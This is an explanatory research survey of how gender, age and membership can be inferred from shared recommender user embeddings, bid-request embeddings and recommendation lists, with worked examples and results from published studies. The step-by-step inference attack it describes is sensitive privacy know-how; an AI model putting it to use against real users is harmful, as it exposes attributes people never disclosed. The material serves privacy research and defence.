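# Attribute and membership inference from shared user embeddings in recommender systems

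## How ratings become user embeddings and who receives them

A recommender system predicts which films, products or posts a person will like and shows those first. Shopping sites, streaming services and social networks all depend on such systems. For each person, the system keeps a list of numbers, called a user embedding, which it learns from that person's ratings, clicks or purchases. The numbers are unlabeled, so nobody can tell by looking at 0.31, −1.20, 0.07 that they describe a 34-year-old woman who likes horror films. Companies share these embeddings with partners and advertising systems, though they might hesitate to share the ratings themselves.

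A recipient of user embeddings may be able to infer information about the users from them. Attribute inference means predicting a fact the person did not give, such as gender or age. User-level membership inference means trying to determine whether a person's data was used to train a given recommender. Interaction-level membership inference means trying to determine whether the person rated or used a particular item. How well these inferences work depends on where the embeddings come from and who holds them.

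### From a rating table to an embedding

User embeddings are computed from a table with one row for each user and one column for each item. Roy, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems*, distinguish two kinds of feedback that fill it. Explicit feedback consists of the star ratings and reviews people choose to give. Implicit feedback is recorded as they use a site, and consists of their browsing history, clicks and how often they open an item. Roy and colleagues consider explicit feedback more dependable, partly because it includes dislikes, whereas a click is only partial evidence of liking. Implicit feedback is more practical to collect because a company doesn't have to ask users for it.

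Most cells of the ratings table are empty because each user watches only a small fraction of the catalogue. Collaborative filtering predicts the missing ratings from all users' existing ones, assuming that people who agreed about many films will probably agree about the next one. It is more widely used than content-based filtering, which uses descriptions of the items, or hybrids of the two.

Matrix factorization is the textbook form of collaborative filtering. It gives each user and each item an embedding of the same length, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. With two numbers per embedding, a user (p₁, p₂) and a film (q₁, q₂) get the predicted rating p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Here are three invented users and three films, with their embeddings in brackets:

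| | Thriller (2, 0) | Romance (0, 2) | Comedy (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Idris (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Joan (2, 0.5) | 4 | 1 | no rating yet |

Marta's predicted rating for the thriller is 2×2 + 1×0 = 4, which matches the rating she gave it. Joan has not seen the comedy, and her predicted rating for it is 2×1 + 0.5×1 = 2.5, so the system would not recommend it to her. The table is small enough to check this prediction by eye. Marta and Idris both rated the comedy exactly midway between the thriller and the romance, and the midpoint for Joan is 2.5.

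The system starts with only the eight ratings and has to find the numbers in brackets. It begins with random embeddings and adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

Σ [ (r − p·q)² + λ(|p|² + |q|²) ]

The sum runs over the known ratings r, and p·q is the predicted rating. The λ term penalises large numbers so that the embeddings do not fit every quirk in the data; the designer picks its weight. One common procedure takes the ratings one at a time. Suppose the films already have the right embeddings, λ is zero and Joan's embedding starts at (1, 1). The prediction for the thriller is 2 and she gave it 4, so the error is 2. The procedure multiplies the film's embedding by the error and by a small step, say 0.1, and adds the result to Joan's: (1, 1) + 0.1 × 2 × (2, 0) = (1.4, 1). The prediction for the romance is 2 and she gave it 1, so the error is −1 and her embedding becomes (1.4,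 0.8). After enough passes through the ratings, it settles at (2, 0.5). The same rule updates the films' embeddings, with the roles of user and film swapped. Real systems typically use tens or hundreds of numbers per embedding.

Using the first number to represent a taste for thrillers is one arrangement that reproduces the ratings, but others would work equally well. For example, doubling every user's first number and halving every film's leaves all nine predictions unchanged. Because embeddings from different training runs can't be meaningfully compared, an attacker needs examples from the same run. With those examples, the arbitrary scale doesn't matter, since a classifier trained on the doubled numbers learns weights half as large.

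Other recommender designs also produce user embeddings. A neural recommender typically passes the user's and the item's embeddings through neural network layers, instead of just multiplying them, and trains the embeddings together with the layers. A graph-based recommender treats each rating as a link between a user and an item, and computes a user's embedding partly by averaging the embeddings of items and users one or two links away. An autoencoder compresses a user's whole row of ratings into a narrow layer and learns to reconstruct the row from that layer, whose values serve as the user's embedding.

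### How the data leaves its holder

The simplest way to share user embeddings is for one company to give them to another. For example, a film service may know a lot about customers a bookshop knows almost nothing about. The film service (the source company) gives its user embeddings to the bookshop (the target company), which uses them to recommend books to the customers they share.

A federated recommender trains on users' devices instead of collecting their ratings in one place. Each device sends model updates (gradients or changed parameters) to a server, and the user's embedding can stay on the device. But the updates still depend on the user's ratings. In the example above, Joan's rating of the thriller would shift the film's embedding by 0.1 × 2 × (1, 1), which is her current embedding times a constant.

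Recommendation lists are a third way to expose information about a user's embedding, because other people can often see them, for instance on a shared television or account. The system computes the list from the embedding, so the list narrows down what the embedding can be. If Joan's screen shows the thriller first, then the comedy, then the romance, anyone who knows the three films' embeddings can conclude that the first number in her embedding is larger than the second. A long list from a big catalogue reveals more.

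Online advertising is the newest route for sharing user embeddings. When a page loads, the publisher's software sends out a bid request, a message describing the advertising slot and the visitor, and buyers' software responds with a price within a fraction of a second. Bid requests have long carried segment labels such as "car buyer". An opinion column, AdExchanger's *Why Binary Audience Decisions Aren't Fit For The Agentic Era*, argues on commercial grounds for replacing the label with an embedding, because a label cannot distinguish a keen shopper from someone who read one car article three weeks ago, so both attract the same bid.

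### Agentic Audiences

The current attempt to standardise this is Agentic Audiences, which began at LiveRamp, a company that helps businesses match and share customer data. On 3 November 2025, LiveRamp's Travis Clinger announced in *Accelerating the Future of AI with Standards and Governance* (Clinger, 2025) that the company was moving its repository to IAB Tech Lab, the nonprofit standards body for digital advertising. The project was then called the User Context Protocol. IAB Tech Lab renamed it in January 2026, according to the timeline in *Is the future agentic?* (Hann, 2026), a briefing for members of the British trade association IAB UK.

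IAB Tech Lab's *Agentic Audiences in OpenRTB*, which fits the format into the industry's standard bid request, defines three types of signal. Identity signals describe who the user is, based on hashed identifiers, segments and behavioural history. Contextual signals describe what the user is doing at the moment, including page content, time of day and device. Reinforcement signals record how the user responds to advertising, from impressions to purchases. One embedding may combine all three types. It typically holds 256 to 1,024 numbers of four bytes each, for a total of up to about four kilobytes.

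These embeddings thus draw on much wider behaviour than ratings, and the specification's example model name, "sbert-mini-ctx-001", suggests a model that embeds text. Experiments on film ratings are relevant by analogy, but they do not measure how much an Agentic Audiences embedding reveals.

Prebid, the open-source software that many publishers use to run their advertising auctions, has a module that adds the embeddings to bid requests. According to Prebid's *Agentic Audiences Real-Time Data Module*, the module looks for an entry left by an embedding provider, first in the browser's local storage and then, if it finds none, in a cookie. It decodes the entry and copies each embedding into the part of the bid request that holds user data, along with the embedding's length, its signal types and the name of the model that produced it. The module does not validate any of this, and IAB Tech Lab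 asks recipients to reject embeddings whose stated length does not match the data. Reading from storage is subject to the same consent controls as Prebid's other data modules, so refusing consent can stop an embedding from leaving the browser, but the controls do not limit what a bidder computes from an embedding that has already left.

Privacy is a prominent part of the pitch. IAB Tech Lab's project overview, *Agentic Audiences*, says the embeddings "represent intent and response patterns without exposing raw user data", and IAB Canada's *Preparing for the Agentic Era* describes a "privacy-preserving architecture". Read literally, the claim is fair for raw data, because a bidder does not receive the browsing history, but it does not cover inference. The overview also lists as an advantage that similar intents and behaviours have similar embeddings, and an attribute classifier relies on exactly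 this regularity. The model name in each request helps a buyer compare embeddings from the same model, and it would help an attacker in the same way.

Some of the intended uses are close to attribute inference. At the time of the donation, the trade publication PPC Land reviewed the technical documentation and found audience-discovery models whose embeddings encode demographic patterns, as well as models that produce an embedding of each user's propensity to buy. It also reported stronger protections in the protocol's specifications, including encryption of personal information and private set intersection, which lets two companies find their common customers without revealing the rest. The bid-request text contains neither and does not call for added noise. It stores the embedding in Base64, which writes binary data as ordinary characters, and includes the few lines of code that turn it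 back into numbers. It leaves consent and data handling to whoever implements it.

It is harder to establish how widely companies use the format. In March 2026 Hann reported limited production deployments and advised members to learn about the standards but not yet to implement them widely. That July IAB Tech Lab released version 2.3 of its Agentic Advertising Management Protocols, which include Agentic Audiences. TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Upgrades Open Framework for Agentic Advertising* lists version 1.0 of Agentic Audiences in that release as ready for transactions. PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* cautions that a field in the bid request is useful only once both sides of a sale read it. Rijo (2026) reports in *IAB Tech Lab gives industry until October 22 to weigh in* that the next draft of the protocols appeared in September and centres on how buying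 and selling software exchange proposals before a purchase. Digiday's *'Future of targeting'* found that media agencies were experimenting tentatively with embeddings and had no agreed technical language. In late 2026 the format works and publishers can switch it on, but these accounts don't report how many have.

### Who is in a position to attack

The four routes lead to four kinds of attacker. The most important for shared embeddings is the curious partner, a recipient that follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn more from what it receives. A bidder that receives embeddings in advertising requests is in much the same position. A partner is dangerous because it may already know the gender or age of some users from its own customer accounts. It can train a classifier on those users and apply it to everyone else in the transfer. An attacker without inside access may instead build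 a shadow model, an imitation of the target recommender trained on data the attacker chooses. The attacker then knows exactly who the shadow model's members are and can study how they differ from non-members.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it may already know |
|---|---|---|
| Curious partner | User embeddings, sometimes item embeddings too; in advertising, also the page and device | Attributes of its own customers, who serve as labelled users; which model produced the embeddings |
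| Server of a federated recommender | The model update from each device in each round, unless encryption hides single updates | The model's design, the current item embeddings, which device sent which update |
| Fellow participant in joint training | The shared model after each round | Its own data and updates, the training procedure |
| Outsider | Recommendation lists, or whatever else the service displays | The catalogue, public rating datasets from which to build a shadow model |

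How much a participant can learn about another's update depends heavily on how many participants there are. If two companies train together and the server adds up their updates, each can recover the other's update by subtracting its own from the change in the shared model. With ten thousand phones, the same subtraction gives each phone only the sum of the other 9,999 updates.

### How to score an attack

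Reported success rates are easy to misread because many datasets contain more users from one group than another. If 700 of 1,000 users are men, an attacker who ignores the embeddings and always guesses "man" is right 70% of the time. The accuracy reached by always guessing the most common answer is called the majority baseline. An attack has extracted information from the embeddings only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

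Suppose a real attack correctly identifies 560 of the 700 men and 210 of the 300 women. Its accuracy is 77%, which looks like a modest gain over the 70% from always guessing "man". Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, gives a clearer picture. The attack gets 80% for men and 70% for women, so its balanced accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for always guessing "man". Blind guessing between two classes always scores 50% on this measure, however imbalanced the data. With more classes the score is lower, such as one third for three age groups.

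F1 combines precision and recall for a chosen class. Precision is the share of the attacker's "woman" answers that are correct, here 210 of 350, or 60%. Recall is the share of women whom the attack finds, here 70%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.65. The score depends heavily on the class. For men, the same attack has an F1 of 0.83, barely above the 0.82 from always answering "man". Some researchers average F1 over the classes, which gives 0.74 here. Others pool all the answers first. If each person belongs to exactly one class, the pooled F1 equals accuracy and must again be compared with the majority baseline. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret if researchers don't report how they averaged it.

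Membership inference needs a different metric because an attack can identify a few members with high confidence even if it does little better than chance on nearly everyone else. Consider 1,000 members of a training set and 1,000 non-members. One attack flags 550 members and 450 non-members. Another flags 100 members and one non-member. Both have an accuracy of about 55%, but only 55% of the people flagged by the first attack are members, compared with 99% for the second. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate reflects this difference. The experimenter fixes the false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly flagged, at a small value such as 0.1% and reports the share of members the attack correctly flags. For the second attack, that share is 10%. Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above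 a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. As with accuracy, a small group of very exposed people may have little effect on AUC.

Even the second attack gives weaker evidence of membership when members are rare. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are members, it would flag ten members and about ten non-members, so about half of the people it flagged would not be members.

Experiments on defences also report recommendation quality, because a system that recommended items at random could protect everyone's privacy but nobody would use it. The experimenter usually withholds an item that each person chose and checks whether the system recommends it. Hit rate at 10 is the share of people whose withheld item appears in their top ten recommendations. NDCG at 10 gives more credit when the item ranks higher. With one withheld item per person, first place scores 1, third place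 scores 0.5, and anything below tenth scores 0.

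## Why ratings carry attributes that nobody entered

A film service that never asks for its users' gender can often infer it from their ratings. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed this using only ratings and the stated gender of a relatively small number of users. The study used MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million ratings that 6,040 users gave to 3,706 films. The dataset records each user's gender, so experimenters can check every guess.

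They turned each user into a row of numbers, one per film, using the star rating or zero if the user hadn't rated the film. They trained standard classifiers on nine tenths of the users and tested them on the remaining tenth, rotating the groups so that each user was tested once. *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019), which reproduced the experiment, reports that logistic regression, which gives each film a weight and adds up the weighted entries, predicted gender correctly for 80.2% of users, with an AUC of 0.85. Always guessing "man" would be right 71.7% of the time, because 4,331 of the users are men, so the classifier made about 30% fewer errors than that baseline.

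Strucks and colleagues did not have the original code, so they wrote their own. Their logistic regression had an AUC of 0.81 and an accuracy of 76%, which rose to 81% when they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The finding holds up, but without the rescaling, accuracy is only four points above the majority baseline.

The test also gives the attacker training data from the same service as the targets. Slokom (2024), in *Towards Purpose-Aware Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Predictive Applications*, notes that this makes such attacks somewhat stronger than they would be in the real world. This objection is fair for an outside attacker but less so for a curious partner, whose customers appear in the same transfer as everyone else.

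### Asking the right questions

The BlurMe group later studied how few ratings an attacker needs. In *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013), the attacker is the recommender. Companies that run recommenders often ask new users to rate a few items. Because the company chooses the items, it could pick films whose ratings reveal gender while appearing to learn about the user's tastes.

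The attack adds one term to matrix factorization. The predicted rating becomes p·q + z, where z is an offset that each film has for women and another that it has for men. The recommender learns the offsets from users who disclosed their gender. When a new user rates some films, it works out how probable those ratings would be from a woman and from a man, averaging over all the embeddings the user might have, and picks the likelier answer. This comes down to the sign of

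δᵀM(r − m)

Here r lists the user's ratings. For each film, m lists the midpoint between the two offsets, and δ lists half the gap between them. With a single film, M is a positive number. If the offsets alone predict 4.1 stars from women and 3.5 from men, the midpoint is 3.8, so a rating of 4 suggests the user is a woman and a rating of 3 suggests a man. With several films, M gives less weight to patterns that personal taste could explain. Five high ratings for similar romances count as fewer than five separate pieces of evidence, because a fondness for romances would produce them all.

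The simplest method asks everyone about the same films in the same order, starting with those that have the largest gaps. The adaptive method chooses the next film after each answer. For every remaining film, it calculates the expected chance of a wrong guess across the ratings the user might give, then picks the film with the lowest.

With 20 films per user, the adaptive method was nearly as accurate as classifiers that used people's complete histories. After ten questions it was 3–20% more accurate than the alternatives, depending on the dataset. The fixed list did about as well at predicting gender on MovieLens and political party in a survey of television viewers, so an attacker may not need the adaptive method. Rating predictions were about as good as when the questions came in random order, so users would have little reason to suspect an attack. However, the simulation could only ask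 about items the user had already rated. Real newcomers will not have seen many of the films, so an attacker would need to ask more questions.

Bhagat and colleagues also ran the classifiers on complete histories for comparison. The baselines below follow from the class ratios they report. AUC values are in brackets.

| Attribute | Majority baseline | Logistic regression | Classifier with offsets |
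|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, MovieLens | 71% | 80.4% (0.87) | 77.3% (0.83) |
| Age 18–35 or 36–65, MovieLens | 57% | 82.7% (0.91) | 75.1% (0.83) |
| Gender, 50 television shows | 64% | 70.5% (0.76) | 64.6% (0.68) |
| Democrat or Republican, 50 television shows | 62% | 70.7% (0.78) | 69.5% (0.75) |
| Gender, Flixster films | 63% | 78.9% (0.86) | 60.6% (0.65) |

Relative to baseline accuracy, age leaks much more than gender on MovieLens. The classifier in the last column looks worse than it is because it assumes both classes are equally common, but it also has a lower AUC than logistic regression. One likely reason is that logistic regression uses the zeros that mark unrated films, while the classifier with offsets learns only from the scores of rated films.

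### Rating a film at all

*Protecting Implicit Sensitive Information from Inference Attacks* (Strucks, 2019) measured how much the scores matter by replacing every rating in MovieLens with a 1, so that the data showed which films each user had rated but not whether they liked them. The AUC for predicting gender was 0.81, the same as with the original scores.

Ratings carry attributes that nobody entered because people choose which films to watch and which of those to rate. Suppose that 30% of the women on MovieLens and 10% of the men rated a certain film, and that both groups gave it four stars on average. An attacker learns nothing about gender from the score. But the film has about 513 female raters and 433 male ones, so 54% of its raters are women, compared with 28% of all users. Not rating the film is weaker evidence that a user is a man, since 23% of the people who didn't rate it are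 women. A classifier combines evidence of this kind from thousands of films.

Strucks also limited the classifier to a set number of randomly chosen ratings per user. The AUC was 0.54 with one rating, 0.69 with 20 and 0.80 with 200, and further ratings barely raised it. Some films are far more informative than others. When Strucks kept only the 76 films whose average ratings differed significantly between men and women, about 2% of the catalogue, the AUC was still 0.80. Strucks seems to have picked these films using data from all users, including those in the test groups, which may have inflated the AUC slightly.

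Scores alone are useful to an attacker, since the classifier with offsets reached 0.83 on MovieLens with only that information. But they add little once the attacker knows which films a person rated, so a company that deletes the scores and shares the list of titles gives users almost no protection.

A system trained on clicks learns user embeddings only from who clicked on what. In a system trained on star ratings, each rating moves the user's embedding in the direction of the rated film's embedding or away from it, as happened to Joan's, so the final embedding depends on which films the person rated as well as on the scores.

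### Does good prediction force a leak?

The experiments show that ratings reveal attributes, but not that they must. In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2019) use two quantities from information theory to argue that a good recommender cannot avoid some leakage.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If an outcome v takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

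H[v] = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. The conditional entropy H[v|d] is the average uncertainty about v that remains once someone knows d. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(v; d) = H[v] − H[v|d]

It is zero exactly when v and d are independent, and it is symmetric, so d gives as much information about v as v gives about d.

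For example, let v be whether a user likes a certain romance, and suppose half the users are women. If 68% of the women and 32% of the men like it, half of all users do, so H[v] is 1 bit. Knowing a user's gender leaves about 0.9 bits of uncertainty about v, so the mutual information between gender and v is about 0.1 bits.

The first theorem concerns the recommender's prediction of v, written v̂, and any attribute d:

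If I(v; v̂) > H[v|d], then I(v̂; d) > 0.

If the prediction v̂ supplies more information about the outcome v than the attribute d leaves uncertain, then v̂ must reveal something about d. To prove it, suppose v̂ and d are independent. Because independent sources don't duplicate information, together they supply at least the sum of what each supplies alone. The attribute supplies H[v] − H[v|d], and the prediction supplies more than H[v|d], so the total is more than H[v]. That is impossible, because H[v] is the total uncertainty about v. So v̂ and d cannot be independent.

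Resheff and colleagues write that the two sources together supply exactly the sum of the information each supplies alone, which is not quite right because they can supply more. For example, seeing one of two coin flips doesn't reveal whether they match, but seeing both does. The slip is harmless because the proof only requires the two sources to supply at least the sum.

The second theorem extends the result from predictions to the user embedding p:

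I(p; d) ≥ I(v̂; d)

Once training has fixed the item embeddings, the prediction is calculated from the user embedding alone. A calculation cannot add information about the user that its input lacked (the data processing inequality), so the embedding reveals at least as much about the user as the prediction does.

Both theorems are correct, but the corollary that Resheff and colleagues draw from them is too strong. It asserts leakage for "any meaningful recommendation system" and any user characteristic, without the first theorem's condition. In the romance example, that condition requires a predictor that supplies more than 0.9 of the 1 bit there is to know. A predictor that gives yes-or-no answers and errs equally often in both directions must be right almost 99% of the time. For an attribute unrelated to the outcome, H[v|d] equals H[v], and no predictor can meet the condition.

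Below the threshold, a useful prediction may leak nothing. Suppose the romance has subtitles, and that half the women and half the men enjoy subtitled films. The shares who like this one are:

| | Enjoy subtitled films | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% | 46% |
| Men | 54% | 10% |

A recommender that ignores gender and recommends the film to everyone who enjoys subtitles is correct for 72% of users. Its recommendations are independent of gender because equal shares of women and men receive them. Knowing each user's gender would not change any of the yes-or-no predictions. *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues, 2014) presents a more general case, a matrix factorization protocol. Under the paper's model of ratings, the protocol prevents anyone from guessing the private attribute better than chance. No other protocol with that property predicts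 ratings more accurately.

MovieLens appears to be far below the threshold. The ratings have a variance of 1.25, and the matrix factorization that Strucks and colleagues trained had a typical error of 0.88 stars. If the errors are roughly normal, its predictions supply about ½ log₂(1.25/0.77), or 0.35 bits, of information about each rating. The ratings have an entropy of about 2.1 bits and gender only 0.86 bits, so knowing gender leaves at least 1.2 bits of uncertainty about a rating, several times what the predictions supply. The theorem therefore does not imply that these predictions reveal gender. Yet classifiers recover gender from the same ratings, and Resheff and colleagues found both gender and age in embeddings trained on them, so a recommender's leakage has to be measured even when the theorem does not guarantee any.

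### Learning more than the task

Another, more general reason to expect leakage is that models can learn to recognise attributes outside the task they were trained for. Song and Shmatikov (2019) call this overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained neural networks on images, text and medical records, then trained a second classifier to predict another attribute from the numbers in the last layer before the output.

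A network trained to tell men's faces from women's also revealed race with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. Another gender classifier, trained on photographs of 500 people, revealed which person was in the picture 34% of the time, compared with 1.4% for always guessing the most common person. The closest case to a recommender was a network that predicted star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews. Its last layer revealed which of 137 people wrote a review 33% of the time, compared with a baseline of 16%.

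Correlation between the task and the attribute explains little of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between gender and race in the face data was 0.035. Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so that race could not help during training, and the last layer still revealed the race of new faces with 61–62% accuracy. They conjecture that complex data leads networks to learn general-purpose features that are also useful for other tasks. They support this with the finding that a gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people.

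Song and Shmatikov did not test recommenders, and their face experiments are only a partial analogy. A photograph shows a face directly, whereas ratings contain information about gender only to the extent that men and women behave differently. Where they do, leakage should be more likely than in the face experiments, because an embedding that encodes the difference predicts ratings better. Song and Shmatikov conclude that it may be impossible even to list everything a model has learned. A company that trained its embeddings only to predict ratings therefore cannot assume that a recipient can predict nothing else from them.

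## Inferring gender, age and other attributes from an embedding

A company that receives a file of user embeddings and already knows the gender of some people in it can try to infer the gender of everyone else. It doesn't need the ratings, the item embeddings or access to the recommender. When Resheff and colleagues described this attack in 2019, most research on privacy in recommender systems was about whether an outsider could recover the training records. They knew of no earlier work on inferring facts absent from a recommender's training data.

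### The attack step by step

The attacker first collects embeddings from a single training run, since embeddings from different runs aren't comparable. A curious partner receives them in the transfer, and a bidder can store the ones that arrive in bid requests.

Next, the attacker needs labelled users, meaning users whose attribute it already knows. For example, a bookshop that asked customers for their gender at sign-up can find those customers in the film service's file and label each embedding with the customer's gender.

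The attacker then trains an ordinary classifier on these pairs. Logistic regression, for example, calculates the probability that a user with embedding p is a woman as

P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·p + b))

Here w holds one weight for each number in the embedding, and b is a constant. Training adjusts both until the formula gives high probabilities to the labelled women and low ones to the labelled men.

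Finally, the attacker applies the formula to everyone else. Suppose training on many labelled users of the invented film service gives w = (1.2, −0.8) and b = −0.5. Marta, at (2, 1), and Idris, at (1, 2), were among the labelled users, and the formula gives them probabilities of 75% and 29% of being a woman. Joan never stated her gender. Her embedding is (2, 0.5), so w·p + b is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% probability that she is a woman. The attacker can calculate this without knowing that the first number measures a taste for thrillers.

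The attacker can also estimate how accurate its guesses are by keeping some labelled users out of the training data and testing the classifier on them.

Inferring gender from an embedding takes little skill, because a weighted sum of the embedding's values works nearly as well as the best classifier tested. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried a range of attackers on undefended MovieLens embeddings in *RAID*, a paper that proposes a defence. A single layer of weights, much like the formula above, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.9% for gender. Adding a hidden layer of 100 units raised this only to 75.4%, and further layers did not help. A single decision tree did much worse, at 63.8%.

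### Who has enough labelled users

Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the user embeddings and that its labelled users are drawn at random from the same population as its targets. In most of their experiments, the attacker trains on 80% of the users and tests on the other 20%. *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same split.

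Few partners would know the gender of 80% of the people in a transfer, but the attack doesn't depend on it. Feng and colleagues also gave the attacker smaller shares of the MovieLens users:

| Share of users labelled | Balanced accuracy, gender | Balanced accuracy, three age groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70.9% | 56.1% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 58.8% |
| 60% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| 80% | 75.7% | 63.4% |

A fifth of MovieLens is at most about 1,200 people, which a medium-sized retailer could easily match.

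The assumption of a random sample is more doubtful. Customers who fill in an optional gender field may differ from those who leave it blank, and people who use both services may differ from those who use one. None of these recommender experiments measures how much such a mismatch would reduce the attacker's accuracy. A study of hospital records gives some idea. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) trained a classifier to identify Hispanic patients in Texas from the other fields in their records. With 5,000 labelled records from across the state, 62% of its 100 most confident predictions were correct. With 5,000 records from the hospitals with the fewest patients, where a smaller share of patients are Hispanic, the figure fell to 44%. Records from the seven busiest hospitals worked as well as the statewide sample.

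A curious partner with customer accounts fits the assumptions fairly well. An advertiser fits them less well, because it can link an embedding in a bid request to a person it knows only if the request also carries an identifier it recognises. Zhang and colleagues name advertisers and data brokers as possible attackers, and a broker may hold the ages and genders of a large part of the population. A bidder without such records could obtain labelled users, though not a random sample, by paying a few hundred volunteers to state their gender and let it observe their bid requests.

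### What undefended embeddings reveal

Resheff and colleagues trained their recommender on MovieLens 1M with Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which adjusts the embeddings until films a user has rated score higher than films the user hasn't. With 50 numbers per embedding, their classifier predicted gender correctly for 77.8% of users, compared with 71.7% for always guessing the majority gender, so it made about a fifth fewer errors. Across seven age groups, it was right for 44.9% of users, compared with 34.7% for always guessing 25–35, so it made about a sixth fewer errors.

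Shortening the embedding hardly reduced the accuracy of gender inference, which was 77.6% with 20 numbers and 77.0% with ten. Weinsberg and colleagues' logistic regression, which used the ratings themselves, reached 80.2%. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, but ten numbers seem to preserve more than half of the full history's improvement over the baseline.

Feng and colleagues tested more datasets and more kinds of recommender. Besides MovieLens they used two collections of music listening, LFM-2B and Last.fm-360K, and KuaiSAR, a log from the short-video app Kuaishou. On each they trained a matrix factorization model, a neural one and a graph-based one, with 32 numbers per embedding. The attacker was a small neural network. These are its balanced accuracies before any defence:

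| Dataset and attribute | Blind guessing | Matrix factorization | Neural | Graph-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M, gender | 50% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 70.2% |
| MovieLens 1M, three age groups | 33.3% | 62.2% | 62.4% | 56.6% |
| LFM-2B, gender | 50% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 61.6% |
| LFM-2B, three age groups | 33.3% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 33.6% |
| Last.fm-360K, gender | 50% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Last.fm-360K, three age groups | 33.3% | 56.6% | 53.7% | 57.9% |

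The graph-based recommender leaks the least on two datasets and the most on the third, so a company can't protect its users just by choosing a particular design.

The failure to predict age on LFM-2B is harder to explain. The same three age groups (under 35, 35 to 45 and over 45) are fairly predictable from Last.fm-360K, and the LFM-2B embeddings contain enough information to reveal gender. LFM-2B may have too few older listeners to train on, but Feng and colleagues don't discuss this. A set of embeddings can leak one attribute without leaking another, so a company has to test each attribute separately.

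The table leaves out KuaiSAR because its results are hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues list its second attribute as having two categories, which would put blind guessing at 50%, and the attack scored between 43% and 58% on the undefended embeddings. But on the defended models the score is often exactly 33.3%, as it would be if the attack always guessed the same one of three categories. The undefended embeddings leak the attribute if it has three categories, but barely leak it if it has two.

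Two experiments on MovieLens agree reasonably well about how much gender leaks, though they measure it differently. Feng and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 75%, against a baseline of 50%. Resheff and colleagues report an accuracy of 77.8%, against the 71.7% reached by always guessing "man". To compare them, assume that the classifier's scores for men and for women follow two bell curves of equal width. A balanced accuracy of 75% then means that the centres of the curves are about 1.35 standard deviations apart. With the real mix of MovieLens users, the best cut-off would classify 79.5% of them correctly, which is close to Resheff and colleagues' figure. It would identify 91% of the men but only 49% of the women, because "man" is usually the safer guess in a doubtful case.

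### When the attacker sees only recommendations

Someone without a user's embedding may still see what the system recommends to that user. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents an attack called RAPI that starts from each target's top 20 recommendations. Its strongest version also uses the viewing or listening histories of some other users, called contributors.

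RAPI first builds a surrogate model, which imitates the real recommender and has item embeddings the attacker can read. The attacker trains several candidate recommenders on the contributors' histories and keeps the one whose recommendation lists overlap most with the real recommender's. The real recommender in the experiments was graph-based, but plain matrix factorization imitated it best, matching about 62% of its top 20 recommendations on MovieLens.

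The surrogate has no embeddings for items that no contributor has used. For these, RAPI feeds each item's title to BERT, a language model that turns text into 768 numbers, and a learned mapping converts the result into the surrogate's format. RAPI then extends each target's list from 20 items to 50 by adding the items most similar to those already on it. A classifier learns a weight for each item and predicts the attribute from the weighted average of the items' embeddings.

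Zhang and Liu compared attackers with different amounts of information, all of whom had access to labelled users. The table below shows accuracies on MovieLens 1M, with the best result given where they tried several classifiers.

| What the attacker has besides the lists | Gender, 10% of users labelled | Gender, 90% labelled | Age, 10% labelled | Age, 90% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.0% | 71.0% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
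| The real item embeddings | 73.3% | 73.8% | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| Item titles (RAPI) | 73.5% | 73.9% | 35.1% | 41.2% |
| Item titles and 90% of users' histories (RAPI) | 76.1% | 76.4% | 38.8% | 46.5% |
| *Always guessing the commonest answer* | *71.7%* | *71.7%* | *34.7%* | *34.7%* |

An attacker who uses only the lists does slightly worse than one who ignores them. Adding item titles raises accuracy for gender to about two points above the baseline. The best result, 76.4%, means about 17% fewer errors than the baseline, almost as large a reduction as Resheff and colleagues achieved by attacking the embeddings themselves. However, that attacker has 90% of the service's histories and so is hardly an outsider. With histories and labels for a tenth of the users, RAPI reached 75.2% accuracy for gender and 37.1% for age.

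Gender inference improved more from adding users' histories than from adding labels. Adding the histories of a tenth of the users raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while increasing the share of labelled users from 10% to 90% raised it by less than half a point. Extending the lists from 50 items to 120 added only 0.3 points.

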